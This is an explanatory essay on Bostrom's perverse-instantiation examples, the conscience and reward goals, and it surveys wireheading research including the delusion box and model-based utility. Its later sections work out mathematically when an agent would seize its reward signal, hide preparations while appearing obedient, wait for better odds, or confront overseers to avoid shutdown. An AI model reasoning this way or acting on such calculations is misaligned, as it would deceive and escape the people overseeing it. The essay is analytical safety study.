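# Final goals that defeat their purpose: maximising discounted reward and avoiding a bad conscience

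## Two final goals that defeat their own purpose

*Superintelligence* (2014), by the philosopher Nick Bostrom, is about what could happen if people built machines far more intelligent than themselves. In its eighth chapter, Bostrom lists a few goals that a designer might think safe to give such a machine, each with a way of fulfilling it that the designer would hate.

Two goals on the list concern the AI's own inner workings. One is "Act so as to avoid the pangs of bad conscience". The designer hopes the AI will behave well because bad behaviour would make it feel guilty. Bostrom's AI instead acts to "extirpate the cognitive module that produces guilt feelings". It can then do anything without feeling guilty, which achieves the goal as written. The other goal is "Maximize the time-discounted integral of your future reward signal", which means collecting as much reward as possible, with earlier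 reward counting for more than later reward. The designer expects the AI to earn its reward by doing what its trainers want. Bostrom's AI instead takes over the mechanism that delivers the reward and holds the signal at its maximum.

In both cases, the designer wanted good conduct but made the goal a clear conscience or a high reward, because these usually accompany good conduct. A capable enough AI can achieve either without behaving well. Bostrom calls this perverse instantiation, meaning that the AI satisfies the stated criteria of its goal in a way that violates the intentions of the programmers who defined it. The idea is much older than computers. Grace (2014), in *Superintelligence 12*, told an online reading group on Bostrom's book that genies are famous for perverse instantiation and that King Midas had similar problems.

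### Final goals and expected utility

An agent pursues a final goal for its own sake and an instrumental goal as a means to something else. Somebody who buys a train ticket to visit a friend wants the ticket only instrumentally, and would lose interest in it if the friend turned up at the door. In the conscience example, the designer cares about good conduct and thinks of guilt as a means of getting it, but gives the AI the absence of guilt as its final goal. Good conduct is then only instrumental for the AI, which would have no reason to behave well if it could avoid guilt some other way.

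The designer also can't count on the AI's intelligence to correct this. Bostrom argues that how intelligent an agent is puts almost no limit, in principle, on what its final goal could be. He calls this the orthogonality thesis. By intelligence he means skill at prediction, planning and means-ends reasoning. A machine could be very good at all of these and still have a final goal that concerns only the number of grains of sand on a particular beach.

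How does such an agent choose what to do? Bostrom mostly assumes that it maximises expected utility. A utility function gives every possible outcome a number, higher for outcomes that better achieve the final goal. For each action open to it, the agent multiplies the utility of each possible outcome by the probability of that outcome given the action, and adds up the results:

EU(action) = Σ P(outcome | action) × U(outcome)

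Suppose, with invented numbers, that an AI maximises expected utility and has the goal of making people smile, measured in hours of smiling per person per day. Telling jokes reliably gets it two hours. Paralysing everybody's face into a smile would get it twenty-four, but if people catch the AI in the attempt, they will switch it off and it will get nothing. At a 5% chance of success, the paralysis plan has an expected utility of 0.05 × 24 = 1.2, so the AI tells jokes. At a 50% chance, the figure is 12, so the AI tries to paralyse people. It switches plans once the chance of success rises above one in twelve. Its goal stays the same, but an observer who had only seen it tell jokes would have thought it charming.

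Some readers in Grace's group rejected the assumption behind this arithmetic. In the discussion under *Superintelligence 12*, one objected that people don't optimise but settle for a good enough answer and move on to the next problem, and that a sensibly designed mind would likewise not reduce all its concerns to a single number. Another replied that human minds are messy because natural selection made them, and that somebody writing a mind from scratch could give it a single utility function. The reply shows that such an agent is possible, which is all Bostrom's examples require, but not that anybody will build one. Finding out whether a particular trained system resembles a maximiser requires testing it.

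### From smiles to conscience to reward

Each of the second, third and fourth goals on Bostrom's list is meant to avoid what went wrong with the one before it. The first goal is "Make us smile". The AI paralyses human facial muscles into constant beaming smiles, which achieves the goal more completely than jokes could. The obvious fix is to add a clause forbidding direct interference with facial muscles. The AI then produces the same smiles by stimulating the part of the brain's motor cortex that controls those muscles, which the clause does not forbid.

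The next goal, "Make us happy", names the mental state itself rather than its outward signs. Bostrom grants for the sake of argument that programmers could define happiness in terms a computer can use, which he regards as a hard problem. The AI then implants electrodes in the pleasure centres of our brains. He adds that it would be more efficient to copy human minds into a computer, give them the digital equivalent of a drug, record one minute of ecstasy and play it on a loop for ever, provided that the copies still counted as "us".

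Bostrom grants that a superintelligent machine may well know that nobody meant this. But its final goal is to make us happy, and that goal doesn't include doing what the programmers meant. At most, the machine has an instrumental interest in their intentions. It might study them so that it can pretend to share them until it is strong enough to stop pretending.

A reader in Grace's group gave another argument for the same objection. Suppose an AI is told to make ten paperclips and then stop, without killing anyone or otherwise disturbing the world. If the AI cannot correctly understand the part about not disturbing the world, the reader argued, there is no reason to think it can understand "make ten paperclips" either. This is a good point about understanding, but it doesn't make the designer's job any easier. The reader conceded that nobody specifies an AI's original goals in English, and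 Bostrom thinks some goals are far easier to put into code than others. It is easy to write a program that measures how many digits of pi a computer has calculated and stored, but not one that reliably measures human flourishing.

If the AI does not care what we meant, maybe the trouble is that it lacks a conscience. Bostrom considers guilt as a remedy because expecting to feel guilty sometimes stops people from doing wrong. However, the proposal he tests gives the AI only the wish to avoid feeling guilty, and the AI responds by interfering with itself, rather than with human faces and brains as in the earlier examples.

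Other writers have worried about AIs removing their consciences, though usually for a different reason. An essay on the Lifeboat Foundation's website reports the concern that self-improving AIs might remove any conscience programmed into them, or build successors without one. Such an AI would remove its conscience because it interfered with some other goal. Bostrom's AI would remove its conscience even if its only goal were to avoid a bad one, so a designer could not prevent the removal by making the AI more devoted to that goal.

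Bostrom adds the last goal on the list, reward, as one more example outside this chain. Unlike the others, it is easy to write in code, and programmers already use it routinely in reinforcement learning. In this method, an agent takes an action, its surroundings change, and it receives an observation and a number called the reward signal. The program or learned model that computes this number is the reward function, though a human trainer can also supply the number directly. The agent then adjusts its behaviour to receive higher numbers in future. A trainer who wants a robot to tidy a room can press a button whenever the room looks better, without having to define tidiness.

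Bostrom chose a proposal that some AI researchers have taken seriously. Everitt and Hutter (2016) found his case for robust goals convincing, but they still described reinforcement learning as the most promising framework then available for controlling generally intelligent agents, and praised its simplicity.

The words "time-discounted integral" in Bostrom's version describe how the agent adds up reward over time. Discounting means counting later reward for less than earlier reward, so that with a discount factor γ of 0.9 per step a reward ten steps away counts for about a third of the same reward now. The agent's total is then

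r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + γ³r₃ + …

where r₀ is the reward it receives now, r₁ the reward one step later, and so on. An integral is the same sum taken over continuous time. In the formula in *Self-Modeling Agents and Reward Generator Corruption*, a paper on agents of this general type, γ lies strictly between 0 and 1, so the future always counts for something and never for as much as the present. None of these symbols refers to a tidy room, or to the trainer. They refer to the numbers that arrive.

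### Where the word "wireheading" comes from

Bostrom calls the seizure of the reward mechanism wireheading. The word comes from science fiction that drew on real experiments. In the early 1950s James Olds, a psychologist newly arrived at McGill University in Montreal, put an electrode into a rat's brain and missed the region he was aiming at. *James Olds* (Thompson, 1999) reprints his account of what followed. The rat kept returning to the corner of its box where it had received a small electric shock to the brain. Olds could lead it to almost any spot by giving it another shock for each step in the right direction. A rat that had gone 24 hours without food learned to run to the point in a maze where the shock came, and it always stopped there instead of going on to the food.

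In these trials the experimenter controlled the current with a button and used it to steer the rat. Then the rat was given a lever that worked the current, so it no longer had to go anywhere in particular for the reward. After a few minutes of learning, it was stimulating its own brain about once every five seconds. Olds and Milner (1954) published the finding that December in *Positive reinforcement produced by electrical stimulation of septal area*, calling the reward's control over the animals "extreme" (quoted in NeuWrite West's *Olds & Milner, 1954*). Four years later Olds (1958), in *Self-Stimulation of the Brain*, reported on a rat that pressed more than 2,000 times an hour for 26 hours, slept, and started again at the same rate. Other rats crossed a grid that shocked their feet, and put up with far more pain to reach the lever than hungry rats did to reach food. The effect depended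 on where the electrode sat: with some placements the rats slowed down markedly in long sessions, as if they had had enough.

In Larry Niven's 1969 novella *Death by Ecstasy*, the police find a man who has apparently starved to death in a locked apartment while a device plugged into his head stimulated the pleasure centre of his brain. Niven calls such a person a wirehead.

The analogy with AI fails in one important respect, because the rat controlled the lever but not the supply of current, while Bostrom's argument is about an agent that controls both. In Thompson's reprinted account, when the experimenter turned off the current, the rat pressed the lever about seven more times and went to sleep.

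### How far Bostrom's claim goes

Bostrom says the reward scheme fails when the AI obtains a decisive strategic advantage, a condition that retellings often omit. He uses the term for a lead in technology and other resources large enough for complete world domination. Here it means enough power that no rival or overseer can stop the agent. Before that point, pleasing the trainer may well be the best way to get reward, and the scheme may work as intended. Afterwards, the agent gets the most reward by seizing the reward mechanism.

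He makes the same point earlier in the chapter with an AI whose goal is to make its project's sponsor happy. For a long time it does this by giving helpful answers, showing a delightful personality and earning money. It gets better at all of this as it grows more capable, until it thinks of putting electrodes into the sponsor's brain instead. If it is still too weak to get away with that, it may keep the idea to itself. Its good behaviour while weak is therefore poor evidence of how it will behave once it is stronger.

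The condition is slightly imprecise, because Bostrom also gives a second explanation of wireheading that does not mention domination. He says that people have to act in the outside world to reach the inner states they want, whereas a digital mind with full control of its internal state can set that state directly. But an AI might be able to overwrite the memory that holds its reward long before it could stop anyone from switching it off. Its choice then would depend on how it expects the overseers to act and how heavily it discounts the future. Bostrom does not work this out in this passage.

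He also does not claim to have proved that every final goal fails. He offers the examples as illustrations, says there may be even more effective ways of perversely fulfilling the same goals, and calls his list of catastrophic failures incomplete. His general conclusion is that many goals that look safe and sensible at first have radically unintended consequences. He adds that a designer who has searched hard for a perverse instantiation and found none should stay worried, since the AI may find one the designer missed. This is sensible advice, but it is a weak argument against any particular goal because it applies equally to every goal, including good ones. The case against a particular goal therefore has to rest on the worked examples.

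He is more open to giving an AI a conscience than the example suggests. Directly after it, he says that getting the AI to do what we meant and giving it some kind of moral sense both deserve further exploration, and he returns to these ideas in chapter 13. In the example, he criticises one way of writing conscience into a goal, as an instruction to avoid a feeling.

A broader objection is that the whole genre is confused about motives. Grace paired the chapter with a passage in which the psychologist Steven Pinker complains that AI dystopias project "a parochial alpha-male psychology onto the concept of intelligence". Pinker also says that being smart is not the same as wanting something. Bostrom could accept this second point as stated, since it is close to his own orthogonality thesis. The first does not apply to these two cases, because one AI aims to be free of guilt and the other to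 keep a number high, and neither seeks power for its own sake. Pinker could still fairly ask why these goals would harm anyone else. For the reward case, Bostrom answers that the AI would gather resources without limit to protect its signal, a failure he calls infrastructure profusion.

### Questions to put to a proposed final goal

Someone who has to judge a final goal, for a real system or an imagined one, can put these questions to it in order.

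1. Does the goal refer to something in the world, or to a signal that is meant to track it?
2. If it refers to a signal, would seizing the signal pay, given the agent's chance of success, what it loses if it fails, and how heavily it discounts the future?
3. Once the agent controls the signal, what does it still have reason to do?
4. If the goal is to avoid a feeling such as guilt, what besides good conduct would keep the feeling away?
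5. What kind of failure would this be, and would it leave anybody the chance to try again?
6. Does the trained system actually pursue this goal, or did its designers only intend it to?
7. What change to the goal would remove the shortcut, and how does the changed goal fare under the same questions?

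## Find out whether the goal refers to the world or to a signal

To judge a final goal, start by writing down the variable it is about, meaning the quantity that determines how well the agent is doing. Suppose a designer wants a robot to keep a room clean. The designer could give it any of these goals:

- Reward goal: keep the number in your reward register as high as possible. (A separate program raises the number when the room looks clean.)
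- Camera goal: make sure that your camera shows a clean room.
- Floor goal: keep the floor free of dust.

The reward goal is about a signal inside the robot, the camera goal is about its observations, and the floor goal is about the world. As long as the robot can only move around and sweep, it will sweep under any of these goals, so an observer couldn't tell which one it has. If it learns to write to its own memory and handle paper, it can satisfy the reward goal by putting a large number in the register, or the camera goal by taping a photograph of a clean room over the lens. Neither trick achieves the floor goal, because the dust is still there.

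A goal can also be about the agent's beliefs, such as being confident that the room is clean. This is harder to cheat than the camera goal. A robot that has taped up a photograph remembers doing it, so it has no reason to think the room is any cleaner. To become confident, it would also have to erase the memory or damage its own reasoning. In a note to his ninth chapter, Bostrom distinguishes an AI that wants reward tokens from one that wants to believe it has them. A false memory of receiving tokens would satisfy only the second.

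A goal about the world can still go badly wrong. "Make us smile" is about human faces, and Bostrom's AI achieves it by paralysing them. A robot with the floor goal might lock the family out of the room. A designer who writes down the variable learns only whether the agent could succeed by interfering with a signal, an observation or a belief.

Designers can get this wrong without noticing. Yampolskiy (2014), in *Utility function security in artificially intelligent agents*, retells an early case from Eurisko, a program Doug Lenat developed in the late 1970s to make discoveries, partly by changing its own rules. Eurisko rated each rule by how often it had contributed to a good result. A rule then appeared that got a very high rating just by searching for highly rated rules and adding itself to the list of rules that had proposed them. Lenat wanted the rating to measure usefulness, but Eurisko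 calculated it from a list that the rules could edit.

### The delusion box

In *Delusion, Survival, and Intelligent Agents*, Ring and Orseau (2011) tried to work out mathematically which kinds of agent would fool themselves if they had the chance. Their agents are variants of AIXI, Marcus Hutter's model of an ideal learning agent, which no real computer could run. Such an agent considers every computer program that could be producing its observations, gives each a prior probability, and discards those that conflict with what it has seen. It then takes the action with the highest expected utility, using a weighted sum over future steps. According to the wiki entry *Delusion Box*, Eliezer Yudkowsky had already argued that AIXI would find ways to control its reward channel.

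Ring and Orseau put a device between the agent and the rest of the world. They call it the delusion box, and it works like this:

o = d(oᵉ)

Here oᵉ is the observation the world sends, d is a program the agent chooses, and o is what the agent receives. At first d passes everything through unchanged. The agent can replace d at any step with a program that alters or ignores the observation. The photograph over the lens is a crude delusion box.

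They then compare four agents that differ in what they count as utility and how they weight the future. The reinforcement-learning agent receives a reward between 0 and 1 as part of each observation. It can program the box to report a reward of 1 for ever. Let p be the probability it gives to the existence of a working box, and r the average reward it expects if it never uses one. Trying the box is worth at least p × 1 per step. Leaving it alone is worth at most p × r + (1 − p) × 1, which generously assumes that the agent would earn perfect reward in a world without a box. The agent therefore uses the box, at the latest, when

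p > 1 / (2 − r)

The agent needs to be about 67% sure that the box works if honest work yields an average reward of 0.5, and about 91% sure if it yields 0.9. A higher reward for honest work therefore only raises the confidence the agent needs, and Ring and Orseau assume that it has explored enough to become that confident.

The goal-seeking agent gets a single payoff when its observations show that it has reached its goal, and each step of delay halves the payoff. If honest work would take ten steps and the box could produce convincing observations in three, the agent will use the box if it thinks the box has more than a 1 in 128 chance of working. The prediction-seeking agent scores a point whenever it correctly predicts its next observation. It programs the box to produce something predictable, since the real world would sometimes surprise it.

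Only the knowledge-seeking agent resists the box. It tries to rule out as many possible environments as it can, and it learns nothing about the world from observations it wrote itself. Ring and Orseau conclude that the ideal version of this agent will not use the box consistently, and suggest that such an agent may be the best basis for artificial general intelligence.

The agents that do use the box don't all lose the same amount of information about the world. The reinforcement-learning agent can fake its reward and still see everything else clearly, because reward is only one part of what it receives. The goal-seeking and prediction-seeking agents have to replace their observations, so they can no longer see the world. Ring and Orseau compare the reinforcement-learning agent to a drug user who keeps the ability to reason. This weakens the hope that an AI would become harmless once it had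 wireheaded.

Ring and Orseau present most of their case as "statements" and "arguments" rather than theorems and proofs. They assume unlimited computing power and a box whose program the rest of the world can't access. In this part of the paper, they also assume that nothing can damage the agent, so it has nothing to lose by using the box. A real robot's owner would notice the photograph and take it down. Ring and Orseau identify which goals give an agent a motive to deceive itself, but whether the agent would act on that motive depends on drawbacks that their model leaves out.

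*AIXIJS* (Aslanides, 2016), a master's thesis at the Australian National University, demonstrates the idea in a web browser. Aslanides built small approximations of these agents and put them in a maze where one tile dispenses reward. For one demonstration he added a tile that changes the agent's sensors, so that everything it perceives after stepping there comes with the largest reward the software can handle, about 10¹⁶. The agent could plan only six steps ahead. It searched for the dispenser as usual until the special tile came within six steps, then went straight to that tile. After that, every action brought the same reward, so the agent had no reason to do anything useful.

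The demonstration shows the agent choosing to wirehead, but not discovering how. The agent headed for the tile before ever standing on it, so it must have started with a model of what the tile did. The maze also had no overseer. Still, until the tile came within range, the agent behaved exactly like one whose goal was to find the dispenser.

Aslanides also tested knowledge-seeking agents, and the results count against Ring and Orseau's recommendation. Two of them, which sought out observations they could not predict, kept watching a source of random noise and stopped exploring. A third, which measured how much it had learned, explored normally. So an agent that would ignore the delusion box may still get stuck watching something like television static. A knowledge-seeking agent also would not clean the room unless it expected to learn something from it.

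### Calculating utility from a model of the world

Three of Ring and Orseau's agents fail because their utility depends only on what they observe. At about the same time, two other researchers proposed calculating utility differently.

Daniel Dewey's starting point in *Learning What to Value* (2011) is that reinforcement learning in the real world can only produce agents whose goal is to maximise expected reward, which is not a goal that humans have. He proposes an agent that applies a utility function to its whole history of actions and observations. Since the designer can't write down the right utility function, the agent considers many candidates and weights each by the probability that it is the right one:

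value(action) = Σ P(history | action) × [ Σ P(U | history) × U(history) ]

The outer sum runs over possible futures and the inner sum over candidate utility functions U. Suppose the cleaning robot has two candidates, one for a clean floor and one for a clean picture. A future in which the robot tapes up a photograph scores high under the picture function and low under the floor function, because the history includes the taping. If the evidence strongly favours the floor function, the robot won't tape up the photograph.

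This depends on what the robot treats as evidence that a utility function is the right one, which somebody has to specify. The forum post *value learners and wireheading* shows a further difficulty by spelling out the rule. The agent judges each possible future by the utility functions it would believe in if that future came about. If its actions can influence the evidence, it has a reason to produce evidence for a utility function that is easy to satisfy. For example, the robot might do well under this rule by persuading its owner to say that dust is fine. Everitt and Hutter later adapted Dewey's idea into a design called value reinforcement learning, in which reward serves as evidence about the right utility function.

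In *Model-based Utility Functions*, Hibbard (2012) has the agent first learn a model of its environment and then calculate utility from the state of that model. He got the idea from thinking about his dogs. He couldn't see them as he wrote, but he believed they were resting in the kitchen and was glad they were reasonably happy. His satisfaction depended on his mental model of the dogs, not on what he could see. He adds that watching a film changes his observations without changing what he believes about the real world.

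In one of his two worked examples, a variable s in the environment is either true or false and takes a new random value every fourth step. The agent has a sensor that shows s, and an override that makes the sensor show whatever the agent chooses. At each step the agent guesses the next value of s, and its utility is 1 if the guess matches s and 0 if not.

With the override off, the agent is certain of the value of s on three steps out of four and guesses right half the time on the other, so it averages 0.875. With the override on, it loses track of s and averages 0.5, so it leaves the override off. If one symbol in the utility function is changed so that the guess has to match the sensor instead of s, the agent can average 1 by making the sensor show "true" and guessing "true" every time. It then keeps the override on and no longer observes s.

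An agent that only ever sees the sensor can still learn that s and the sensor are different things. In Hibbard's example, it learns this by experimenting during a training period. It switches the override on for a step or two, changes the reading, and switches the override off again. The sensor then returns to its earlier value, so something other than the sensor must have stored that value. The agent also needs to keep track of its own actions, because if its utility depended on observations alone, it could not account for having turned the override on.

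Hibbard acknowledges that he has two examples and no general proof, and that an agent that had learned a perfectly predictable environment would gain nothing from continuing to observe it. He does prove that an agent of this general type would not choose to rewrite its own utility function, but only if the environment can't read or alter the agent's program and the agent makes changes only for a strict improvement.

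The designer also has to describe the goal before the agent has learned its model, and hope that the description matches the right part of the model. It might match nothing, or several things. Hibbard's example is "1 when John Smith is healthy, and 0 otherwise", which requires the agent to recognise both John Smith and health. In a short web note, *Wireheading, the Delusion Box and Model-Based Utility Functions*, he responds to the worry about inaccurate models by saying that they cause much simpler failures than wireheading. For example, if he mistook a pistol for a hair dryer, he might shoot himself in the head while drying his hair.

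I expect small mistakes to be a more common problem than large ones, and a designer should worry more about them. For example, the description "clean floor" might match a variable in a robot's learned model that stands for "floor that looks clean on camera". The robot would then have the goal of making the floor look clean on camera, even if its model were completely accurate. Hibbard's method lets a designer state a goal about the world, but the designer still has to check which variable matches the description.

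In a footnote to *Intelligence Explosion and Machine Ethics*, Muehlhauser and Helm (2012) set aside reinforcement-learning agents, which might wirehead, and consider future AIs that value states of affairs. They add that a reinforcement-learning agent might never become superintelligent, because it doesn't model itself and so can't protect or improve its own hardware. If they are right, Bostrom's reward-seeking superintelligence might never exist. But their reason would not apply to a reward-seeking agent with a good model of itself.

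### Wouldn't it know what we meant?

A machine clever enough to take over its reward mechanism would surely know that its designer wanted a clean room, but knowing this would not change its goal. Bostrom makes the same point about the goal "Make us happy". He says the AI may know what we meant but will care about it "only instrumentally", a phrase quoted in an essay published by IEET. The robot can use its knowledge of the designer's intention to predict when the designer will be angry, but it chooses its actions by their effect on the variable in its goal.

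Richard Loosemore thinks this reply assumes a strange and brittle kind of machine. In *The Maverick Nanny with a Dopamine Drip* (2014), he attacks scenarios in which an AI drugs people or rewires their brains because it was told to make them happy. He says these scenarios assume a design he calls Canonical Logical AI, which stores its knowledge as explicit statements built from symbols with clear meanings and chooses actions by calculating expected utility from explicit goal statements.

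Loosemore thinks that people who write about these machines also give them a "Doctrine of Logical Infallibility", under which no evidence of faulty reasoning can make a machine reconsider its conclusions. Yet an intelligent machine would know that its concepts are vague, that its probabilities contain errors and that it has to cut its searches short. If its programmers told it that the dopamine plan was an obvious result of a design error, it ought to take them seriously. He argues that a machine that knew all this and still treated its conclusions as infallible would be incoherent, and that it would probably notice the problem and modify itself to be safe. In a version he posted on a forum, *Debunking Fallacies in the Theory of AI Motivation*, he claims only that the result would be "(probably) safer".

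He proposes an alternative he calls swarm relaxation, in which a large number of simple elements adjust to one another until they satisfy many weak constraints as well as they can. The machine's motives work the same way, so no single goal statement can ruin everything. He says there are no working examples of a human-level Canonical Logical AI, but he counts about seven billion people as working examples of swarm relaxation.

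Loosemore's argument is strongest against an AI that is trying to work out what human happiness is, because such an AI could be wrong, and the programmers' horror is good evidence that it is. The reward-seeking AI hasn't made a mistake of this kind. Its goal is to maximise a number, the number is at its maximum, and nothing the programmers say gives it reason to think otherwise. It could be right about this even if it doubted all its conclusions. Ring and Orseau's argument requires an agent that maximises a quantity calculated from its observations, but the agent doesn't have to store its knowledge as explicit statements.

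Swarm relaxation would be a better answer if it left the AI with no single variable to maximise, because there would then be no one quantity for it to take control of. Today's leading AI systems are neural networks, whose parts look more like Loosemore's swarm than his logical machine. But developers also train them by reinforcement learning, and how a system stores knowledge doesn't determine what it will pursue. His seven billion human examples are also less reassuring than he suggests, since Yampolskiy counts nicotine, alcohol and heroin as common forms of human wireheading.

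*Superintelligence as superethical* (Petersen 2016) has a more interesting argument, because it starts from things that Bostrom accepts. Even "maximise paperclips" is much too vague to program. It doesn't settle whether staples count, or paperclips 20 nanometres long, or paperclips that nobody could ever use because all the paper has gone. Nobody can answer every such question in advance, so an AI with a complex goal has to learn the details. Bostrom's own proposals for giving an AI human values also rely on learning.

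Petersen argues that an AI can learn its final goal by using coherence as its standard, meaning how well its possible goals fit with one another and with its beliefs. He thinks people work out what they want in much this way, and he reads Dewey's design as an example of it. His proposal is a reply to the objection that an AI can't learn a final goal, because it would need a standard for telling better answers from worse ones, and that standard would then seem to be its real final goal.

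He then extends coherence from one agent to others. A coherent AI has to make plans that its future selves will carry out. Because it can copy and rewrite itself, it will find no sharp line between a future self and a descendant that carries on its goals. By the same reasoning, Petersen says, it will see itself as carrying on its designers' goals, and will ask why they wanted paperclips. It will also find no sharp line between its designers' goals and everybody else's, so it will end up looking for the most coherent way to combine them all. Petersen thinks this is more or less what ethical reasoning is.

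I find the first half of this argument much more convincing than the second. An AI that is still working out its goal has good reason to study what its designers wanted. Adopting the goals of people in general is a much bigger step, and coherence alone doesn't seem to require it, since someone can be perfectly coherent and still not care about strangers. Petersen himself puts the chance that superintelligences will automatically be ethical at only about 30%.

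A related claim is that any real superintelligence would be good at ethics and would therefore give up a bad goal. In *AI, orthogonality and the Müller-Cannon instrumental vs general intelligence distinction*, Häggström (2021) replies to a version of this claim by the philosophers Vincent Müller and Michael Cannon. He agrees that a superintelligent AI could think about its final goal. But if that goal is to make paperclips, the AI will judge a proposed new goal by how many paperclips would result from the change, which will usually be fewer than if it kept its current goal. He allows for exceptions, such as a stronger AI that threatens to destroy every paperclip it finds unless the paperclip AI changes its goal. He also admits that he hasn't settled what would happen if there are objective moral truths.

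Häggström and Petersen mostly discuss different kinds of AI. Häggström's already has a definite goal and judges every alternative by it, while Petersen's is still finding out what its goal is and so has nothing definite to protect. An AI that learns its values from people could begin like Petersen's and end up like Häggström's. What it had learned by the time it stopped learning would then matter a great deal.

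None of this helps with the reward goal. That goal refers to a number the machine already receives, so the AI has no vague concept to interpret and nothing to ask its designers. Petersen makes an explicit exception for goals simple enough that an AI need not learn them. He somewhat doubts that a superintelligence could have such a goal, but says that if it could, "we would still be in serious trouble".

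The conscience goal refers partly to the world and partly to a signal. To feel guilty at the right times, an AI would have to learn a detailed idea of wrongdoing, and Petersen's argument might well apply to that learning. But the final goal in Bostrom's example is to avoid the feeling. The AI could understand right and wrong very well, with all of that understanding inside the conscience module, and still aim to remove the module.

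## Calculate whether seizing the reward signal pays

Ring and Orseau's agents had nothing to lose by using the delusion box. An AI that tried to seize its reward signal in the real world might have to go without ordinary reward during the attempt, and its overseers might catch it and switch it off. Whether the attempt is worth making depends on how much reward the agent gets by behaving well, how likely the attempt is to succeed, how long it takes, and how heavily the agent discounts the future.

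### The total the agent maximises

When time comes in steps, the agent's discounted total, or return, is:

G = Σ γᵗ rₜ

In continuous time, as in Bostrom's wording, it is:

G = ∫ e^(−ρt) r(t) dt

Both totals run from now to infinity. In the second, r(t) is the reward at time t and ρ is the discount rate. The weights fall equally fast in both if γ = e^(−ρ), so a γ of 0.99 per second corresponds to a ρ of about 1% per second.

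If the reward can never exceed 1, the best possible future is to receive 1 at every step, which has a value of S = 1 + γ + γ² + … Multiplying S by γ gives the same series without its first term, so S − γS = 1 and S = 1/(1 − γ). S is 10 when γ is 0.9, 100 when it is 0.99 and 1,000 when it is 0.999. In continuous time, with discount rate ρ, the maximum is 1/ρ.

Without discounting, the total reward would have no upper limit. An agent would accumulate an infinite total whether it received 1 or 0.8 per step forever, so it could not choose between those futures by comparing their totals. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) gives the finite return as one of the mathematical advantages of discounting.

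The same expression, 1/(1 − γ), is a rule of thumb for how many steps ahead an agent looks, and rewards beyond that point have little influence (Tallec, Blier and Ollivier, 2019, *Making Deep Q-learning Methods Robust to Time Discretization*). With a γ of 0.99, the agent looks about 100 steps ahead.

### A worked example

Suppose an obedient agent earns a reward of c per step for ever, where c is less than 1. To seize the signal, it has to go k steps without any reward. With probability p it succeeds, and then it receives 1 per step for ever. If it fails, its overseers switch it off and it receives 0 for ever. The two choices are worth:

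Obeying: c / (1 − γ)

Seizing: p × γᵏ / (1 − γ)

The factor γᵏ is there because the stream of full reward starts k steps late. Both values have the same denominator, so seizing pays when

p × γᵏ > c

Suppose c is 0.8 and the attempt takes ten steps. With a γ of 0.99, γ¹⁰ is about 0.904, so the agent needs a chance of success above 0.8 / 0.904, or about 0.885. With a γ of 0.999, it needs about 0.808. With a γ of 0.9, γ¹⁰ is only 0.35, so the attempt would lower the agent's expected discounted reward even if success were certain. The table gives the chance of success needed for attempts of different lengths.

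| Discount factor | 100 steps | 10 steps | 1 step | No delay |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | never pays | never pays | 0.889 | 0.8 |
| 0.99 | never pays | 0.885 | 0.808 | 0.8 |
| 0.999 | 0.884 | 0.808 | 0.801 | 0.8 |

These numbers are invented and don't estimate any real system's behaviour, but they show two separate reasons for the agent not to seize the reward signal. They are the delay, which matters less the more patient the agent is, and the risk of losing a good existing reward, which matters however patient it is. No agent in the table will give up a guaranteed 0.8 per step for less than an 80% chance of 1 per step.

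Bostrom's condition, a decisive strategic advantage, removes both reasons. If nobody can stop the agent, p is close to 1. If it can also act at once, k is close to 0. Then p × γᵏ is close to 1, so it exceeds c unless c is also close to 1. Discounting protects the overseers only by reducing the value of delayed reward, so it gives them no protection from an agent that doesn't have to wait.

Very heavy discounting is a partial exception. With a γ of 0.5, the agent would not accept even one step without reward, even if it were certain of success. According to *Superintelligence 13*, Bostrom lists heavily discounted reward among the possible ways to keep an AI cooperative. But an agent with a γ of 0.5 values a reward ten steps away at about a thousandth of the same reward now, so it would be little use for work that needs planning.

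### What changes the threshold

The example assumes that the agent earns nothing while it prepares. Suppose instead that it can prepare in secret and go on earning c until the moment it strikes. Seizing is then worth

[c × (1 − γᵏ) + p × γᵏ] / (1 − γ)

and this is more than c / (1 − γ) exactly when p > c. The discount factor has dropped out altogether. The agent with a γ of 0.9, which would never make an open ten-step attempt, will make a secret one if its chance of success is above 80%. A designer who relies on discounting therefore also has to make sure that the agent can't prepare while it works.

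The example also assumes that obedience is safe for the agent. *Formal Analysis of AGI Decision-Theoretic Models and the Confrontation Question* (2026) models an agent that has a fixed probability of being shut down by humans at each step unless it confronts them. Confrontation carries a one-time penalty, after which the agent receives the same reward per step as before, with no further risk of shutdown. Removing that risk can be enough to make confrontation worthwhile, even though the agent gains nothing else.

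If an obedient agent has a probability q of being shut down at each step, obeying is worth only c / (1 − γ(1 − q)), so overseers who often shut down well-behaved agents give them a reason to rebel. In the worked example with a γ of 0.99, a q of 1% lowers the value of obeying from 80 to about 40, and the chance of success the agent needs for a ten-step attempt falls from 0.885 to about 0.44. With a γ of 0.999, that chance falls from 0.808 to about 0.07, because the more patient agent has more future reward to lose and will take a much bigger gamble to protect it.

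A milder punishment for failure would also lower the threshold. If the overseers put the agent back to work at a reward of 0.5 per step after a failed attempt, the agent with a γ of 0.99 would need a chance of success of about 0.77 instead of 0.885.

An agent that passes the threshold may still wait for a better chance. Suppose γ is 0.99, an attempt takes ten steps, and an attempt made now has a 90% chance of success. Seizing now is worth 81.4, compared with 80 for obeying forever. If 20 more steps of obedience would raise the chance to 99%, waiting is worth 87.8. *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (2025) reaches the same conclusion without the arithmetic, arguing that an AI that expected humans to shut it down for tampering would hide its intentions until it had a workable plan for taking over.

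Opportunity cost helps the overseers. *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions* (2024) considers systems that can influence the reward they receive, for instance by manipulating a user's preferences. A system has an incentive to do this only if it gains more reward than it gives up. If it plans only a short way ahead, it may not have time to make up the reward it gave up, and some kinds of influence take too many steps for it to consider at all. Other kinds are quick enough that they remain possible however short-sighted the system is.

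### Exponential discounting and its rivals

With a fixed γ, each step of delay reduces the value of a reward by the same proportion. This is exponential discounting, often called geometric discounting in reinforcement learning. People don't always behave this way. In an example from Lattimore and Hutter's *Time Consistent Discounting* (2011), many people would rather have $110 in 31 days than $100 in 30 days but, once the 30 days have passed, would rather have $100 immediately than wait a day for $110.

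Hyperbolic discounting can produce this change of mind. It gives a reward d days away a weight of 1/(1 + κd), where a larger κ means a more short-sighted agent. If κ is 1, $110 tomorrow is worth $55 today, so the agent prefers $100 today. Seen from 30 days earlier, the $100 is worth about $3.23 and the $110 about $3.44, so the agent prefers the $110. An exponential discounter would compare $100 with γ × $110 both times, so it would make the same choice.

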